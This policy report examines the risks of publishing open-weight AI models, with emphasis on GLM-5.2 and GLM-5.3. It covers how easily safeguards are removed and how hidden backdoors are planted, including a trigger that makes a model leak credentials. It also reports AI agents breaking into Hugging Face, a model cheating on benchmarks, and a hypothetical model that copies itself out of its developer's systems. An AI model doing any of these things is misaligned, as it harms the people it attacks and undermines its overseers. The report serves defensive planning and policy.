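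Vetted access can solve part of this problem. Anthropic's Defense tier now permits incident investigation, but a decision takes about two days, so a company needs approval before an attack begins. The company also has to send its data to an outside provider. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

The investigation also did not require exceptional hacking ability. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, the test of multi-stage operations that Anthropic used for its access tiers. It often completed an early stage but failed to continue. Hugging Face's experience is therefore good evidence for publishing models that can analyse an attack, but much weaker evidence for publishing models that can carry one out.

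### Why publication is hard to take back

Microsoft and the other signatories accept that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that altered versions are difficult to trace. If someone finds a way past a closed model's safeguards, its developer can fix the fault for every customer. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of broadly effective ways past the safeguards of two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The developer of an open model can publish a safer version, but an attacker will keep the old one.

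The developer also cannot see what people do with their copies. Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, but it could not have seen the same activity on a private copy. Misuse is therefore hard to count, so a lack of reported misuse is only weak evidence that a published model is harmless.

Anyone who has the weights can also remove the model's trained refusals. Gomes cites a 2025 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that this takes only minutes and a few dozen training examples. The institute also judged that techniques for preventing such tampering were still inadequate. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under a search term for copies that no longer refuse. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* says people make these copies mainly for simulated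 attacks, but criminals can download the same files.

Gomes replies that closed models have the same weakness if customers are allowed to retrain them. In one experiment, researchers compromised the safeguards of an OpenAI model through the company's retraining service for less than $0.20. However, OpenAI can reject a retraining job or shut down the altered model, which a developer cannot do once it has published its weights.

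Removing refusals matters more in more capable models. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues compared copies of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with and without safeguards, at sizes from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They found that the gap between the two in dangerous biochemical and hacking capabilities widened as the models grew. These are older models, but the result suggests that experience with small open models is a poor guide to the risk from large ones.

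### What SaferAI found in GLM-5.2

SaferAI, a safety non-profit, tested GLM-5.2 and two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, on offensive hacking tasks and on biology tasks that could serve peaceful or harmful ends. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the closed models in ability and refused none of the tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark with it.

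The unfinished benchmark makes the test better evidence about refusals than about the gap in hacking skill. But Britain's AI Security Institute also found a short gap. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 level with closed models released four to seven months earlier.

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found more refusals than SaferAI did. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers ran the downloaded model on their own servers. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when the testers added publicly known tricks for getting past refusals. They also gave it ten tasks to develop attacks on software flaws, without an openly malicious purpose, and it refused none. The model answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models, though fewer than other Chinese models.

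Wording may explain much of the difference between the two tests, since GLM-5.2 appears to refuse when a request sounds criminal. Neither test measured how often the model would refuse after someone had altered it. CAISI tested only copies with their refusals intact, and describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Refusing every request would still have offered little protection against a determined attacker with the weights.

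GLM-5.2 was still well behind the best closed models at hacking, but Z.ai published a much stronger successor in August 2026. On a benchmark of flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. Chance could easily explain a difference that small. Tom's Hardware adds that GLM-5.3 refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's models, but that a copy Anthropic had altered refused 6% of them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular's later tests included successful multi-stage attacks.

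The benchmark figures come from Anthropic, which sells closed models. But the company's own account, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), also cites CAISI's separate finding that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking, and acknowledges that defenders can benefit from the model.

People disagree about whether publishing weights helps attackers or defenders more. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated, because a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week as a ransomware group can. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes a test that supports Papadatos, in which a smaller version of GLM-5.3 turned two known flaws into a working attack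 for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention. Attackers can therefore exploit a flaw cheaply once it becomes public, and organisations that install updates slowly will suffer most.

### What developers and users can still control

A developer has to build some of the protection into the model before release. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data limits the harmful information that someone can get from the model by removing its refusals. Filtering suits biology better than hacking, because finding flaws in software draws on the same skills as writing it well. A user who obtains the missing material can also train the model on it, so filtering makes misuse harder but doesn't rule it out.

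The developer can also release a model in stages. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, security partners vetted by Z.ai evaluated the model during that time. Open-source maintainers took about two weeks, on average, to patch a single serious flaw that Anthropic had found, so a two-week delay leaves little time to search widely used software and fix the flaws found. A delay would be more useful if it lasted until software makers had fixed a set share of the flaws the model could find.

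After publication, users need to know whether they have the original model or an altered copy. In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA advised organisations to establish where a model came from before testing how it behaves, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. If the publisher has signed the file, users can check that nobody has altered it. An organisation that cannot get a signed copy should record this as an open risk.

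Testing cannot replace the signature, because an altered model may behave normally until its input contains a hidden cue. The security company ProjectDiscovery produced a version of Alibaba's Qwen model that disclosed a project's credentials when given such a cue. In another experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. Checking the signature would reveal either change if someone made it after publication, but would not reveal a backdoor that the publisher had planted.

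An organisation that runs an open model also has to do the safety work that the provider of a closed model would normally do. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend filtering inputs, checking outputs, restricting access, limiting the rate of requests and keeping people in charge. An organisation can update these controls faster than a developer can retrain and redistribute a model. It should also watch for newly reported flaws and new kinds of misuse. Compressing a model or training it further can weaken its safeguards without reducing its performance.

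These measures protect organisations that choose to use them, but a criminal with a private copy has no reason to filter its answers. The law can make some businesses more careful, and Gomes notes that companies deploying modified models face liability under the European Union's revised product liability rules. But under the EU's guidelines for AI developers, someone who modifies a model becomes responsible as its provider only if the modification is significant, and removing refusals takes too little computing power to count.

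Data centre owners may have some control over large models. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, which occupy 320 gigabytes at one byte each, so many users will have to rent computers to run it. Gomes proposes building controls into AI chips to log large training runs, tie the most capable models to registered copies and regularly prove compliance. However, removing a model's refusals takes too little computing to appear in a log of large training runs, and older chips would remain outside the scheme for years. Tying models to registered copies would also remove much of the freedom that makes open weights attractive.

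### What should decide whether to publish

Supporters of open weights need not support publishing every model. OpenAI signed the July letter, but its president, Greg Brockman, warned in August about open-weight models with hacking skills at or near the state of the art. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes deciding case by case how open each model should be, based on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety.

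Suppose the developer of Heron is considering publishing the model's weights. Attackers will remove the model's refusals, so tests of the ordinary version would reveal little about the risk. The developer should test a helpful-only version, one without refusals, give it good hacking tools, and measure how much it helps both experts and novices. It should then compare the results with what people can already do using the best models whose weights are public.

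The evidence would favour publication if the altered Heron added little to what attackers can already do, and if defenders used it successfully for work that closed models refuse or that involves data they cannot share. The case for publication would be stronger if software makers had already fixed the flaws that Heron finds most easily. Evidence that the altered model could complete attacks that existing open models cannot would count heavily against publication. Evidence that it gave novices substantial help with biological weapons should rule out publication, because vaccines take so long to arrive.

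By this standard, Z.ai had a reasonable case for publishing GLM-5.2 on hacking grounds. Hugging Face made good use of it, and the model could not complete Irregular's multi-stage attacks. Its willingness to answer sensitive biology questions is more worrying, though CAISI measured how detailed the answers were, not whether they were correct. The case for publishing GLM-5.3 was weaker because it nearly matched Mythos Preview on the Chrome benchmark, and open-source maintainers had not yet patched most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

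If developers compare each model only with those already published, a series of slightly more capable models could each pass the test, ending with one that nobody would have agreed to publish at the start. Once GLM-5.3 is available, for example, a slightly better model gives attackers little that is new, and the same is true of the model after that. Developers therefore also need a limit, especially in biology, that stays fixed when a competitor publishes something more dangerous.

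## Preparing society for safeguards that fail

After Z.ai published GLM-5.3, no developer or government could control who had access to its hacking capabilities. Much the same happens if someone steals a copy of a closed model or a rival builds an equally capable one. Some planners therefore focus on helping society withstand the harm that prevention fails to stop.

### Why prevention becomes harder

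Reaching a given level of AI ability gets cheaper over time. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, note that the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, about 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. A government that wanted to control every model above a fixed level of ability would have to supervise more and more small developers, and someday perhaps individuals. Controlling only the leading models is easier, but older models can still cause harm after better ones appear.

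People can also make a model more capable after its release without retraining it. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to do this. Users can give the model more computing time for each problem, connect it to better tools, or supply data that its developer never had. One such technique enabled a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters to perform about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini. Tests before release can therefore underestimate what people will eventually do with a model.

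None of this establishes whether every dangerous ability will spread, or how soon. Prevention and resilience support each other, because a developer that delays the spread by a year gives everyone else another year to prepare.

### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

Bernardi and colleagues trace harm through five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Securing model weights and vetting who gets access limit development and spread. They use "adaptation" for measures that act on the later stages, once a capability exists and has spread. Avoidance makes dangerous use harder or more costly, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedies limit the damage afterwards.

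Bernardi and colleagues' cyber example is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. Governments can avoid some attacks by agreeing to track and prosecute such groups across borders, and by detecting intruders earlier. Grid operators can defend themselves by using AI to find and repair flaws, and by sharing warnings. If the power fails anyway, hospitals need backup generators and engineers need to have practised restarting the grid. Compensation schemes can spread the cost. Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures as illustrations and do not claim that any of them is worth its price. Backup power looks like the safest investment, because hospitals can also use generators after storms.

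The scheme also applies to a group that uses AI to help make a dangerous pathogen. Suppliers can make the attempt harder by checking who is ordering equipment and biological materials. If the group releases a pathogen anyway, cleaner indoor air and good masks reduce infections. Remedies include detecting the outbreak, isolating cases and developing treatments and vaccines. Zaremba writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the OpenAI Foundation will give priority to "pathogen-agnostic" protection, which does not depend on knowing the organism in advance. This is sensible if models could help people make many different pathogens.

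Early detection and general protection matter so much in biology because remedies take a long time to develop. Suppose 100 people have a new disease when doctors first notice it, and cases double every three days. Without effective countermeasures, there would be about 6.5 million cases 48 days later, long before a new vaccine was likely to be ready. If doctors had noticed the outbreak a week earlier, they would have had only about 20 cases to trace.

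### Degrees of loss of control

Loss of control needs its own plans, because there may be no human attacker to deter or arrest. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025) found that existing definitions differed on whether people could still regain control. They placed 12 scenarios from earlier writing on scales of severity (how many people an event harms and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to stop), using economic impact as a rough proxy for both.

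They distinguish three degrees of loss of control. A Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain, and its cost stays below the threshold that American agencies use for national-level events. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, and perhaps very costly, to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and causes the most severe harm possible, such as human extinction.

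The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would probably count as a Deviation. That label helps officials avoid treating every incident as a catastrophe, which Stix and colleagues fear would make people sceptical of the whole subject. But the label could also make a serious warning look minor. The same failure in a model connected to a power grid might have caused Bounded loss of control.

Researchers cannot yet say reliably which abilities or tendencies lead to loss of control, so Stix and colleagues advise limiting what an organisation can already decide: where and for what purpose it uses a model, what the model can use to affect the world, and what it has permission to do. For instance, a scheduling assistant at a power company needs to read the maintenance calendar but doesn't need a connection to the switches.

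They expect commercial and strategic pressure to push capable systems into sensitive work anyway, until a single malfunction could cause loss of control. Solving alignment would not remove this danger, because a system with the right goals can still malfunction. Their argument is theoretical, and they give no probabilities. It depends on organisations continuing to give models more access, which there is good reason to expect because agents need access to be useful.

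### From the first warning to the review

**Detection.** Governments and developers have no agreed list of warning signs, according to the RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). Detection relies on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. An altered open-weight model may have nobody monitoring it.

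The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes graded warnings. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 is when several incidents show a consistent pattern. The signs of Level 4 include measurable harm, strategic concealment, and three or more indicators in a single case. The last sign is important because the first escape may be the serious one. At Level 5, controls have failed and corrections no longer work.

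**Escalation.** Somani and colleagues also found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a post on the LessWrong forum, suggests how officials could decide whether to alert other countries. They would first rate the harm on a five-level scale. If it was not severe enough to justify an alert by itself, they would ask whether containing it required help from abroad and whether any irreversible harm crossed their borders. A near miss could also justify an alert if other developers might have the same weakness.

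**Authority to shut systems down.** In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes accidents from cases in which an AI system works against its operators. In an accident, such as runaway competition for resources among several AI systems, disconnecting the systems from each other may end the danger. Automatic circuit-breakers, like those used in stock markets and nuclear reactors, suit such cases. For a system that resists control, Gruetzemacher recommends deliberate steps of increasing severity, with each restriction kept in place until people have verified that it is safe to lift.

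Who needs the authority depends on how severe the incident is. Class 0 measures affect at most one data centre, so a developer can often act alone. Class 1 measures close networks or many data centres, which requires public authorities. Class 2 measures shut down power or production so widely that billions of people might lose medical care, food or water. Gruetzemacher would reserve these for an imminent loss of human control over society and would require extremely strong evidence, but concedes that it may not arrive in time. Leaders would then have to choose a near-certain catastrophe to prevent a possible one.

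Company-level circuit-breakers are a much better place to start. They are cheap by comparison, and OpenAI's Control Room already stops the models if the switch itself fails, a feature Gruetzemacher considers essential. For larger emergencies, Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, warns that improvising everything would probably take too long. It recommends drafting commitments for particular situations in advance, so that governments do not have to negotiate them from scratch during a crisis.

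**Continuity without AI.** An official will hesitate to switch off an AI system that a hospital cannot work without. Gruetzemacher therefore argues that secure supplies of food, medicine and power make leaders more willing to contain an AI system, because they know the shutdown will do less harm. On a smaller scale, a hospital that schedules operations with AI can keep a paper procedure and practise it. A second AI product is a poor backup if it runs on the same model as the first. *How Frontier AI Reshapes System-Level Security Risk Dynamics in Critical Infrastructure* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) also recommends mapping dependencies, since apparently separate organisations may rely on the same model or cloud service.

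**Recovery.** Containment stops further damage but may leave copies of the AI system intact. Gruetzemacher wants responders to remove the threat before they lift restrictions, because the incident could otherwise start again. Computers would restart in a limited "safe mode" while people checked them. Replacing the affected equipment would give more certainty but cost far more. Gruetzemacher also judges a recovery by whether people keep control of their institutions and future choices, so restoring services quickly by handing more decisions to another AI system could be a bad recovery.

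*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) argues that a review after an accident should examine how the organisation let its controls weaken beforehand. People tend to fix only the immediate cause. Regular audits and checks on every system change can reveal such weaknesses before they cause an incident. For example, restoring Anthropic's filters after their 11-month failure fixed the immediate fault, but a useful review would also examine why no routine check had detected it.

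### When attackers are faster than patches

Suppose a water company takes 14 days to install a patch, while attackers can exploit a newly published flaw after one day. Each flaw then leaves the company exposed for 13 days. Patching can be slow because, as Thapa and colleagues explain, infrastructure has to run continuously, offers few opportunities for testing, and often combines old and new equipment. A faulty update could stop the pumps. Some equipment is so old that it is difficult to update at all. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 28% of the public sector's computer systems were "risky legacy" technology in 2024.

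If serious flaws appear at random, the company can estimate how much of the year it spends with at least one exploitable flaw:

share of time exposed = 1 − e^(−flaws per year × days exposed ÷ 365)

With 20 flaws a year and 13 days of exposure for each, the water company would be exposed about 51% of the time. The British government has cut the time it takes to fix weaknesses in its own systems from 50 days to eight, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. If the water company also patched in eight days, it would be exposed about 32% of the time. But if AI tools then doubled the number of flaws to 40 a year, it would be exposed 54% of the time, slightly more than the original 51%.

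It therefore has to plan for break-ins. Segmentation separates the office network from the pump controls, so someone who gets into the company's email cannot reach the pumps directly. Backups let staff rebuild damaged systems sooner, and manual operation keeps some water flowing while they do. The figures below are invented to show how these measures combine.

| Protection in place | Assumed effect | Average loss per break-in |
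|---|---|---|
| None | Every break-in reaches the controls and stops supply for 20 days | 20 days of supply |
| Segmentation | Only one break-in in five reaches the controls | 4 days |
| Segmentation and backups | Rebuilding takes three days instead of 20 | 0.6 days |
| Segmentation, backups and manual operation | Crews maintain 70% of supply during rebuilding | 0.18 days, or about four hours |

The benefits multiply because segmentation makes an outage less likely, backups make it shorter and manual operation makes it less severe. But the average understates the hardship when attackers do reach the controls, because the company still loses 30% of its supply for three days.

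The calculation is also wrong if one weakness defeats several protections. A supplier's maintenance connection may cross the boundary between the networks. An intruder who can reach the backups can delete them, so the company needs at least one copy offline. Manual operation requires enough people who have practised it, and a company that cut its crews after automating the pumps can't replace them on the day of an attack.

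The company can also disconnect any system it can temporarily do without. On 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. A water company could take its billing website offline for 13 days without much harm, but it could not do the same with its pumps, which is another reason to keep the two on separate networks.

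### When a model is running outside its developer's systems

Suppose a foreign cloud company tells the developer of Heron, a model whose weights are not public, that a customer's account appears to be running the model. The developer does not know whether a person stole the weights or Heron copied itself out. Somani and colleagues advise developers to define escalation procedures in advance and rehearse them. The first day's decisions could be divided as follows.

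| Time since the call | Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | Whether to declare an incident before anyone has confirmed the report | Security officer on duty |
| 1 hour | Whether to pause Heron inside the company and cancel its credentials | Incident lead on duty, without waiting for executives |
| 2 hours | Whether to isolate the rented machines and preserve their contents | Cloud company, at the developer's request; its national authorities if it refuses |
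| 4 hours | Whether to alert government agencies and other developers | Chief executive, or a deputy named in advance |
| 6 hours | Whether to suspend Heron's public service | Chief executive, after hearing from the head of safety |
| 12 hours | Whether to warn likely victims or restrict other networks | National cyber agency for warnings; ministers or regulators for restrictions |
| 24 hours | Whether Heron may resume any internal work | Board committee with outside advice |

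The developer should make the first few decisions before it knows who moved the weights. Pausing Heron internally would disrupt some work if a person was responsible, but leaving it running could let it interfere with the investigation if it moved the weights itself. For the same reason, responders need a communication channel that Heron cannot read, and they should avoid using Heron to analyse the evidence. Hugging Face did something similar after its break-in, using a separate model on its own computers.

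The cloud company is responsible for stopping the outside copy. Its engineers should normally save the machines' contents before shutting them down, so that investigators can see what the model did and whether it sent anything elsewhere. If the copy is attacking someone, they should prioritize stopping it.

The chief executive may want to delay telling the government because the news could frighten customers and investors. A written rule requiring a call about any unexplained copy would leave the executive less discretion. Legal deadlines, where they apply, set only the latest time for a report. The government needs early notice because a developer cannot order other companies to disconnect their computers. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. One isolated copy might be a Deviation in the morning but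 could require a national response by evening if it has become dozens.

The team that depends on Heron should not decide when it goes back into use, because the pause will affect that team most directly. An outside adviser has less reason to accept a convenient explanation.

### Existing programmes and their scale

In October 2026, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called a major cyber attack on the country "likely, if not inevitable", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. He said the government would extend two pilot schemes that had used frontier AI to find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in its systems. The AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre will also develop ways to contain incidents involving AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

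Later that month, the government said it would give the institute another £120 million and spend £100 million on a national AI Biosecurity Lab to detect and track biological threats. These sums are far larger than the institute's earlier grants for protecting society's systems. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* lists 20 research projects with grants of up to £200,000 each, for a total of at most £4 million. In May 2026, the institute began a partnership with Microsoft that includes research on societal resilience.

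Another British agency is trying to make critical software safer with mathematical proofs. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) describes a £59 million programme that offers each defending team between £2.5 million and £3.5 million to verify important systems with AI's help. A separate team would try to break into the systems. If this works, operators could have fewer flaws to patch, though it will not soon replace decades of old equipment.

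National cyber agencies are also advising defenders about frontier models. In *Securing the age of AI*, an NCSC technical director told Powell that AI often speeds up familiar attacks and makes old weaknesses more serious, and she stressed that security fundamentals remain important. In March 2026, the AI Security Institute published work with the NCSC on how defenders can use advanced AI to stay ahead of attackers. The institute's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes one such use, in which models searched the institute's own cloud systems for faulty settings. The NCSC's emphasis on fundamentals applies to the water company, since segmentation and backups protect it whether or not the attacker uses AI.

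The OpenAI Foundation's AI Resilience programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants when Zaremba described it. The programme covers biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Its cyber work will concentrate on important organisations that cannot afford strong defences, a gap that vetted access leaves. The foundation has also pledged $25 billion over the coming years for both resilience and research on curing diseases, but Zaremba does not say how it will divide the money. Work on model safety is mostly prevention, so only part of the $130 million will help society after a failure.

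*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters in its emergency planning, and that a national standards committee issued an emergency guide for generative AI services in September 2025. The security think tank CNAS (2025) judged existing arrangements in the United States insufficient because a few companies held most of the technical expertise and the government was trying to catch up.

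Response plans are probably underfunded given how useful they are. Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked incident-response playbooks third for cost-effectiveness among ways to improve AI security. Writing a playbook costs much less than building a secure data centre.

### Where resilience falls short

A water company can restore lost records from a backup, but society cannot reverse deaths in an epidemic or recover from Strict loss of control. Bernardi and colleagues also warn that some damage may become permanent if society lets it continue even briefly. Society therefore has to rely mainly on prevention for the worst biological threats and for systems that people might never bring back under control.

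Gruetzemacher hopes better infrastructure can make some of those extreme cases recoverable. For example, power stations could keep physical shutdown controls that only people can operate, so an AI system could not take them over through software. This is a good idea for any route to disaster that engineers can identify, but it offers less protection against routes nobody has foreseen. Gruetzemacher also claims that such measures would deter a hostile AI system, which is untested.

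Resilience can also become an excuse for weak prevention. A developer earns money from releasing a model, while hospitals and utilities pay most of the cost of withstanding its misuse. AI companies therefore have an interest in recommending that everyone else adapt. Nine of the 11 researchers on the Goemans paper work at Google DeepMind, and the OpenAI Foundation has close ties to the company that builds GPT-6 Astra. Their arguments may still be right, and Goemans and colleagues do want to keep controls on models. But a developer should not count society's defences as a reason to release a model unless it has checked that those defences exist.

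Governments can make the same mistake by announcing resilience plans that require nothing of developers. Narayan told companies not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control. ITPro quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, as replying that his plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers.

Few people have practised responding to a serious loss of control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of a RAND exercise called "Robot Insurgency", in which participants played senior American security officials and recommended a response to an AI crisis. Such exercises can reveal confusion over who has authority, but not whether engineers could disconnect a data centre or whether a hospital would cope without it.

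Operators can test more of this themselves. A water company can restore a backup onto spare computers, run part of its network by hand for a day, and call its emergency contacts at night to check who answers. A nationwide shutdown is much harder to rehearse because the rehearsal would cause some of the same harm. Governments will have to test such plans one region or one type of service at a time, which will miss some problems that appear only when several fail together.

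## How much time do secrecy and restricted access buy?

Developers who secure model weights, vet users or delay publication are partly trying to give defenders time to prepare. Defenders can need months, whether they are a water company separating its networks or volunteer maintainers working through a backlog of software flaws. How much time they get depends on how long a dangerous capability takes to spread from the first model that has it to models that almost anyone can obtain.

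Secrecy and restricted access delay some attackers longer than others. An intelligence service might steal a model's weights within weeks. A rival developer might train its own model on that model's answers, and a criminal group will probably wait until someone publishes a comparable model.

### How secure are the developers?

Developers don't usually announce where they stand on RAND's scale of security levels (SLs), so outsiders have to estimate it. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, gave a personal estimate in *Security* that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much further behind. About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies broadly at SL3, which should stop criminal groups and disloyal staff but not a capable state.

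Progress of about one level in a year is plausible, since RAND expects its SL3 controls to take six to 12 months. But neither estimate came from an inspection. The essay also treats Anthropic's security lapses in the spring of 2026 as signs that baseline security is low, so its SL3 estimate may be too high.

The public commitments of OpenAI and Anthropic don't establish that either company has reached SL4. OpenAI promises extra security for models that reach its "Critical" threshold, but *Closing the AI Security Gap* finds the details vague or missing. Anthropic has disclosed more. It allows only approved software to run on some systems, which is one of the SL4 measures. It also limits outgoing data, but it enforces the limit in the network, and SL4 requires hardware to enforce it. Its published roadmap shows that its current security falls short of its goals for about a year from now.

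### What has leaked so far

As of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of a leading closed model's weights from its developer's systems. The Meta and Mistral leaks that RAND cited in 2024 became known through press reports. A state that steals a model has good reason to hide the theft, and the victim may never notice, so the lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that the defences work.

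Developers have lost other things, according to Thiergart and *Closing the AI Security Gap*.

| Incident | What outsiders obtained | What they could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| A hacker reportedly entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 | Private information about its technology | Learn from the company's research |
| An engineer left Google with more than 500 documents | Information about chip design | Save time in designing chips |
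| Anthropic misconfigured its content system in March 2026 | Early information about Mythos Preview | Learn what the company was planning |
| Anthropic accidentally exposed the code of its Claude Code application in March 2026 | Software that surrounds the model | Copy or study the application |
| Outsiders used a contractor's access in April 2026 | Use of Mythos Preview | Send it requests until Anthropic cut them off |

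None of these five incidents gave anyone a copy of a model to run and alter indefinitely, so calling them all "model theft" would exaggerate the loss of weights. The first two could still help a rival build a model sooner, and a count of stolen weights alone would miss much of what rivals can learn.

### Distillation needs no theft

A rival can also acquire some of a stronger model's abilities without obtaining its weights, by training its own model on the stronger model's answers (distillation).

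Limits on outgoing data offer little protection against this. A set of 1,000 examples can be enough, and at 2,000 words each, they take up about 12 megabytes. At 100 kilobytes a second, copying them out would take two minutes, compared with 116 days for a 1-terabyte model. The developer can watch for accounts that send suspicious numbers of requests, but large legitimate customers send many requests too.

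Restricting access helps because a rival cannot train its model on answers it never receives. For example, Anthropic passed some high-risk hacking requests sent to Fable 5 on to an older model, so a rival collecting answers would have received weaker ones to those requests.

In July 2026, senior American officials accused Chinese developers of distilling Claude and ChatGPT. They were responding to Kimi K3, a strong new model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, both called the practice stealing. The government was reportedly considering sanctions.

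Transformer acknowledges that nobody knows how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation and how much from Moonshot's own work. Kratsios also claimed that Moonshot had trained K3 on advanced Nvidia chips, either smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand. If he is right, access to chips may explain some of the ability that the officials attributed to copying. Blocking distillation would delay Moonshot much only if the company depends on it.

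The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak results on difficult hacking tasks. A model trained on another model's answers could well be weak where that model refused to answer. But Moonshot may instead have trained Kimi K3 less on hacking, and the government evaluators who measured the weakness did not attribute it to distillation.

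### How far behind are open-weight models?

Most attackers will neither steal nor distil a model, so they have to wait for someone to publish one. Researchers usually measure this delay by finding when a closed model first performed as well as a given open one. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a simple version, which takes the open model's release date and subtracts the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high.

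Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, or eight points on an index that combines many benchmarks. In October 2025, it had estimated the average gap at three months and about seven points.

A difference of one month is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6, with a range from 148.4 to 159.3. That range is wider than the average gap of eight points between open and closed models. Points also don't convert exactly into months. Epoch compares the eight points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

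AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, tested hacking ability in two ways. The first test had 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst might solve to ones that require deep expertise, and each model got five attempts at each task. In the second, models had to carry out long attacks alone on simulated networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps across about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short tasks and almost seven months behind on the networks. In 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

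CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, also found GLM-5.2 about four months behind in hacking, but six months behind overall. Epoch AI instead found a longer lag in hacking than overall. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated the hacking lag from the newer GLM-5.3. That estimate uses an index of about fifteen benchmarks, which Epoch AI says mostly measure how well a model builds attacks from known flaws.

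| Measure | Open model | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Overall, yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| Overall, CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Hacking, CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Hacking, AISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

All of these estimates fall between about three and seven months, which is reassuring because the tests differ so much. They could still be too short or too long. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was better at coding than Claude Opus 4.7, but it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished CAISI test. Public benchmarks may therefore make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. Pogorelec describes a related problem with GLM-5.3, in which memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful bug-finding runs that researchers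 examined. Closed models also draw on memorised code. On the other hand, AISI did not tune its setup for the open models, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly.

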